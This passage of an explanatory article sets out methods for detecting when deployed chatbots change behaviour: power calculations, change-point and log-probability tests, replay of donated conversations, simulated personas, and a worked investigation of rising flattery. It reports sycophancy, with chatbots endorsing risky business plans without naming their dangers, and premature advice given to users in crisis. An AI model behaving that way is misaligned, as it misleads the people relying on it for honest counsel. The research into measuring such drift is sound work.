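*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²*

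With *p₀* = 0.20 and *p₁* = 0.25, this comes to about 1,090.

Conversations on the same account are not independent, because they share a persona, a history and perhaps an A/B test. If each account holds *k* conversations and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes within an account, researchers need to multiply *n* by

*1 + (k − 1)ρ*

With 20 conversations per account and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, so each wave needs about 3,160 conversations, or 158 accounts. Holding 100 conversations on each account would reduce the number of accounts only to 119, while raising the number of conversations to almost 12,000. Adding accounts is usually better than holding more conversations on each one.

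Judge errors raise these numbers further. With the judge described above, researchers would have to detect a rise from 24 to 27.5 percent, which requires about 2,440 independent conversations or 354 accounts per wave. Testing the same accounts in both waves can reduce the number needed, because stable differences between accounts cancel out, but the first probes must not leave memories that affect the second.

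### Finding out when a chatbot changed

Researchers use a change-point test to look for the date that best divides a series of measurements into two periods with different averages. In a simple version, they compare the averages before and after every possible date and note the largest difference. They then shuffle the order of the measurements many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference that large.

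The test can mislead when a change is gradual. If flattery rises by one percentage point a month, from 20 percent in January to 31 percent in December, the best dividing line falls at the end of June. The average is 22.5 percent before it and 28.5 percent after it, even though nothing unusual happened then. Researchers should therefore also check whether a steady slope fits the data better than a sudden step.

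Model equality testing, which Gao and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether two sets of answers to the same prompts could have come from the same system. For example, researchers can collect several answers to each prompt in January and again in July, then compare every pair of answers position by position. If answers from different months differ more than answers from the same month, the system has probably changed.

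This test needs many long answers, so it is expensive to run often. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and some APIs report these probabilities. The researchers send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and check whether the average probabilities have shifted. In tests on 290 slightly altered copies of five open models, the method detected changes better than model equality testing did. Hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

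Chauvin and colleagues also followed 189 model services from ten companies for more than four months. They found 36 likely changes at six of the companies, though users generally expect a model with a fixed name to stay the same.

The method has two drawbacks for studying a deployed chatbot. First, it needs probabilities, which the major chatbots' websites don't display. Even among the APIs available through the gateway OpenRouter, only 23 percent returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this requirement by finding inputs whose answers shift sharply after even a tiny change to the model, then monitoring only those answers.

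The second drawback is that, like any API test, it can miss a change made only in the product. Chauvin and colleagues report that the Grok chatbot on X ran with an altered system prompt on three occasions in 2025.

None of these tests shows what changed or whether it matters to users. A new graphics chip in a data center can set off an alarm, and so could a system prompt that contains the current date. The tests are most useful for deciding when to look more closely. Researchers could run one every day and send their full set of flattery probes whenever it detects a change.

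### Replaying donated messages

Replay works well for measuring the use effect. Researchers can send a donor's January and July messages to the same version with memory off, so that neither the version nor the history can explain a difference in the answers. They can also measure an update effect by sending the same messages to an old and a new version, as long as the provider still offers both.

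The web-search test by Amani and colleagues replayed 1,000 donated opening messages. The table shows the results for all four companies' models alongside the donated conversations.

| Product and replayed model | Donated turns with a search | Replayed messages with a search |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | 6.1% | 14.0% |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.6) | 2.6% | 82.5% |
| Grok (Grok 4.3) | 5.6% | 76.6% |
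| DeepSeek (V4 Flash) | 4.8% | 58.4% |

The last column lets us compare the models, because all four received the same messages. The gap between the two columns doesn't show how the products would have handled these 1,000 messages, because the donated conversations include older models, follow-up messages and each product's own instructions about when to search.

Swapping the search instructions between OpenAI's models is more useful for studying drift, because it separates a model from its instructions. Amani and colleagues took the instructions from copies of OpenAI's system prompts that other people had extracted and published. The table gives the number of searches for two of the models:

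| | With o4-mini's instructions | With GPT-5.3's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 634 | 478 |
| GPT-5.3 | 169 | 140 |

Switching from o4-mini with its own instructions to GPT-5.3 with its own instructions reduces searches by 494. If the instructions change first, they account for 156 and the model for 338. If the model changes first, it accounts for 465 and the instructions for 29. The split depends on the order because the two interact, but the model accounts for more of the drop in both orders. Researchers could use the same design when a provider releases a new model and a new system prompt on the same day, if they can obtain the prompts.

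A replayed user, like a fixed script, can't react to new answers, and better data can't remove this limitation. The July version might praise the bakery owner's plan where the January version asked a question. That praise might have led her to sign a lease, but her recorded messages stay the same in the replay. Replay therefore measures the direct effect of an update but misses any effects that come from changes in the user's behavior.

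Amani and colleagues avoided the problem by replaying only opening messages, but this misses behavior that appears later in a conversation. Another solution, which Williams and colleagues used with ChatGPT conversations, is to supply the recorded conversation, including the old answers, and have the new version write only the next reply. However, the new version may imitate the old answers, which would make the two versions seem more alike than they are.

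Researchers also need to be careful about what they compare with a replayed answer. The original answer in a donor's file may have drawn on her memories, while the replayed one did not. The difference between them is

*f(V₁, ∅, X₀) − f(V₀, H₀, X₀)*

which combines the effect of the update with the effect of removing her history. If memory had made the January answers more flattering, the update could look like an improvement even if it had no effect.

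### Asking questions after real conversations

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used donated conversations to study how a long conversation history affects a model. Three people donated sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One was a coding project with 9,643 turns, and the others were writing and document work with 3,746 and 4,918 turns.

The researchers copied a conversation up to a chosen point, asked a question in the copy, and then discarded the copy. The original did not change, so earlier questions could not influence later ones. This is easy through an API because researchers send the whole conversation with each request. They have no equivalent way to copy a ChatGPT or Claude account with its memory intact.

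The main questions were about the model itself, such as its favorite programming language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers from 0, for a personal opinion stated without reservation, to 3, for the standard assistant reply that it has no preferences. As a control, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler text as long as the real session. The gap is the score after the filler minus the score after the real session.

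The gap was at least 0.30 points in 17 of 23 models and ranged from −0.15 to 1.00, although the highest figure came from a single point in the session. Simple factual questions, such as 7 times 8, produced no gap in 21 of the 22 models tested. The real conversations had changed how most models talked about themselves without affecting their answers to basic questions.

The researchers also measured how quickly the gap appeared in four Anthropic models.

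| Gap after | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 25 | Turn 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.08 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.12 |

Most of the change in the first three models came within 25 turns. If flattery developed in the same way, a chatbot would flatter an account almost as much after its first week as after six months. Researchers who tested only new and six-month-old accounts could mistake this early jump for a slow rise, so they need to test accounts of several ages.

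The study also shows how a small sample can exaggerate disagreement between judges. In a first comparison with five answers per condition, the gap for Haiku 4.5 was 0.80 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and −0.20 with GPT-5. With 25 versions of each question, the gaps were 0.90 and 0.82. Part of the original disagreement arose because some of GPT-5's judgments had been cut off.

The evidence for a history effect in ordinary chatbots is indirect. All three sessions contained Claude's writing, so the other companies' models were continuing a conversation that a different model began. The filler control shows that a real conversation has a different effect from meaningless text, but someone else's real conversation might have had the same effect. Ding and colleagues also describe the text before each question as about 30,000 characters long, far less than thousands of turns would normally fill.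 The study follows a single long session, while a chatbot's memory passes selected notes from one session to the next.

To study flattery, researchers could apply the method to donated conversations about personal plans. They could cut off the bakery owner's history at one, three and six months and ask the chatbot about her loan each time. Another donor's history of the same length would be a better control than filler text.

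### Building simulated users from donated histories

A simulated user can react to new answers but may not resemble anyone real. Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, tried to reduce this problem by basing personas on the chatbot histories of 22 people, who had a median of 364 sessions. A language model sorted each person's sessions by topic, extracted facts and arranged them into stages, so that the persona's life developed over time. The researchers also copied features of each person's writing style.

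Combining each of the 22 life stories with six everyday tones, six tones for discussing health and two levels of health knowledge produced 1,584 personas. Each persona held 60 sessions with an assistant that had a memory. In some runs, the persona went through a crisis at the halfway point, such as suicidal thoughts or severe anxiety. Three kinds of crisis and three versions of the events brought the total to 14,256 simulations.

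The researchers wanted to know whether the assistant gave premature advice, such as urging someone to make long-term plans while they still needed immediate help. In simulations where the persona later returned to the crisis, 7.4 percent of the advice in the crisis-related conversations was premature, compared with 2.3 percent in calm stretches of the same simulations, matched by type of topic and recovery state. Because the comparison was within simulations, the assistant's general habits can't explain the difference.

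The assistant also gave advice less often to personas with an upset tone (65 percent of its turns) than to the others (69 to 73 percent). The underlying life stories were the same, so this use effect comes purely from how people write. If a chatbot's users gradually became more upset, researchers studying drift could mistake the resulting drop in advice for a change in the chatbot.

The 14,256 simulations cover only 22 people, so Min and colleagues rightly compared results by person instead of treating every simulation as independent. They tested an open model, Gemma 4, with a memory system they had built themselves, so the results don't show how any commercial chatbot behaves.

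The personas were only partly accurate. Human reviewers judged 84 percent of a sample of extracted facts faithful to the original conversations. In a separate blind test, reviewers rated 87.9 percent of simulated messages and 88.0 percent of the real person's messages as consistent with the persona. These similar ratings are encouraging, but they do not show that the persona would react as the person did. Researchers could test that by building a persona from the first half of someone's history and comparing the messages it generates with the person's messages in the second half.

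### Donated chats alongside a four-week experiment

*When Chatbots Accommodate* combines 145 usable donated transcripts from Replika and Character.AI with a controlled study. In the study, 110 people talked once a week for four weeks to a GPT-4.1 chatbot that had a minimal system prompt and remembered earlier sessions. These conversations produced 386 transcripts.

The judge labeled what users expressed, such as distress or a request for help, and how the chatbot responded. The researchers then estimated how likely each response was to each kind of message. The probability that GPT-4.1 would ask a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week when users expressed inner distress, and by between 6 and 7 points a week when the distress had an outside cause. GPT-4.1 also became more likely to set boundaries or refer distressed users elsewhere.

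The researchers checked whether changes in the users could explain the decline. The mix of messages hardly changed from week to week, and the decline remained when they recalculated it with the first week's mix. A shift in the kinds of messages people sent is therefore unlikely to explain it, although people may have revealed more about the same kinds of distress as the weeks passed. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, confirmed the main results on a sample.

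An update effect is also unlikely, since the study used one named model for only four weeks. The history effect is therefore the most plausible explanation, but the study had no group without memory to confirm it. The decline may be harmless, because a chatbot that remembers why someone is unhappy has less reason to ask again.

The two parts of the study can't confirm each other because they cover different chatbots. If GPT-4.1 gives more advice than Replika, the cause could be the product, the type of user or the experimental setting. Mitchell and colleagues also note that participants in controlled studies talk on a schedule and know that researchers will read their conversations. Researchers could strengthen the design by collecting donated histories from the product they test in the experiment. They could then check whether the decline also occurs when people use the chatbot for their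 own reasons.

### An investigation from complaint to cause

Suppose that by August, three times as many users as in spring are complaining that a chatbot now agrees with everything they say. Many of the complaints are about business plans, and several come from people who have used the chatbot for years. The figures in this example are invented.

The number of complaints proves little, but researchers can use their content to decide what to measure. They define the behavior as endorsing a risky plan without mentioning its main danger. They also fix their probes, judge and analysis before looking at any other data, so that they can't search through dozens of behaviors for one that happened to change.

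Next, the researchers collect donated histories and compare the same donors' conversations from January and August. One judge scores the answers from both months in random order, and human reviewers check a sample from each month. The researchers also apply the selection corrections described earlier. If the endorsement rate has risen from 20 to 32 percent, they check when it rose. A jump on the same date for most donors suggests an update, while a rise that depends on how long each donor has had an account suggests a history effect.

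Finally, they compare fresh and aged sock-puppet accounts. This works only if they opened accounts and saved answers in January. A team that starts after the complaints can't recover the January version of the product, but it can still ask volunteers to send the probes with and without personalization. Comparing the answers gives a rough measure of how much a user's history currently affects them.

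Detecting a rise of 12 points requires about 206 independent conversations per group, or 30 accounts with 20 conversations each if the correlation is again 0.1. Using an aged account for 20 probes requires a chat mode that reads the account's memory without adding to it.

The table shows possible results for August. In January, the rate was 20 percent in both the donated conversations and the fresh accounts.

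| Donated conversations | Fresh accounts | Aged accounts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 32% | 32% | An update effect |
| 32% | 20% | 32% | A history effect, or an update to the memory system |
| 32% | 26% | 32% | An update effect and a history effect |
| 32% | 20% | 20% | A use effect, or simulated users who are too unlike real ones |
| 20% | 32% | 32% | An update effect that the donations don't capture |
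| 20% | 20% | 20% | No change of this size |

If all three rates are 32 percent, the researchers next need to find out which part of the product changed. Daily change tests can narrow down the date of the change, which the researchers can compare with the provider's release notes. If the API model changed in the same way on the same day, the model is the likely cause. If only the website changed, the system prompt, filters or interface are more likely causes.

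If only the aged accounts changed, a rise that began in the same week in all of them, regardless of age, suggests that the provider changed the memory system, which counts as an update effect. A rise that depends on how long each account has been in use suggests a history effect. The researchers can then give some accounts an unrelated history, such as the retired engineer's garden, to learn whether the content matters or any history produces the rise.

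If fresh accounts reach 26 percent and aged accounts reach 32 percent, 6 points of the rise come from the update and 6 from account history. Part of the history effect may come from the new version and the history acting together.

When endorsements rise for real users but not for either group of test accounts, the best next step is to replay the donors' January and August messages to one version of the chatbot with memory off. If the August messages receive more endorsements, people have changed what they ask or how they ask it. If both sets receive endorsements at the same rate, the cause may lie in real users' histories, which the test accounts failed to reproduce. Personas built from the donated histories would be a better test.

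A rise may appear in the test accounts but not in the donated conversations because the donors seldom ask about risky plans, because the people most affected did not donate, or because the provider is treating the test accounts differently. Volunteers can help decide between these explanations by sending the same probes from their own accounts. If the answers they receive also show the rise, the chatbot has changed for real users, and the donated conversations probably contain too few relevant questions or leave out the people most affected.

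If none of the rates has changed, the complaints may have increased because of news coverage or growth in the number of users. But a study with 30 accounts per group could easily miss a rise of 5 points, or a much larger rise among a small group of users. The researchers should ask the people who complained to donate the conversations they complained about.
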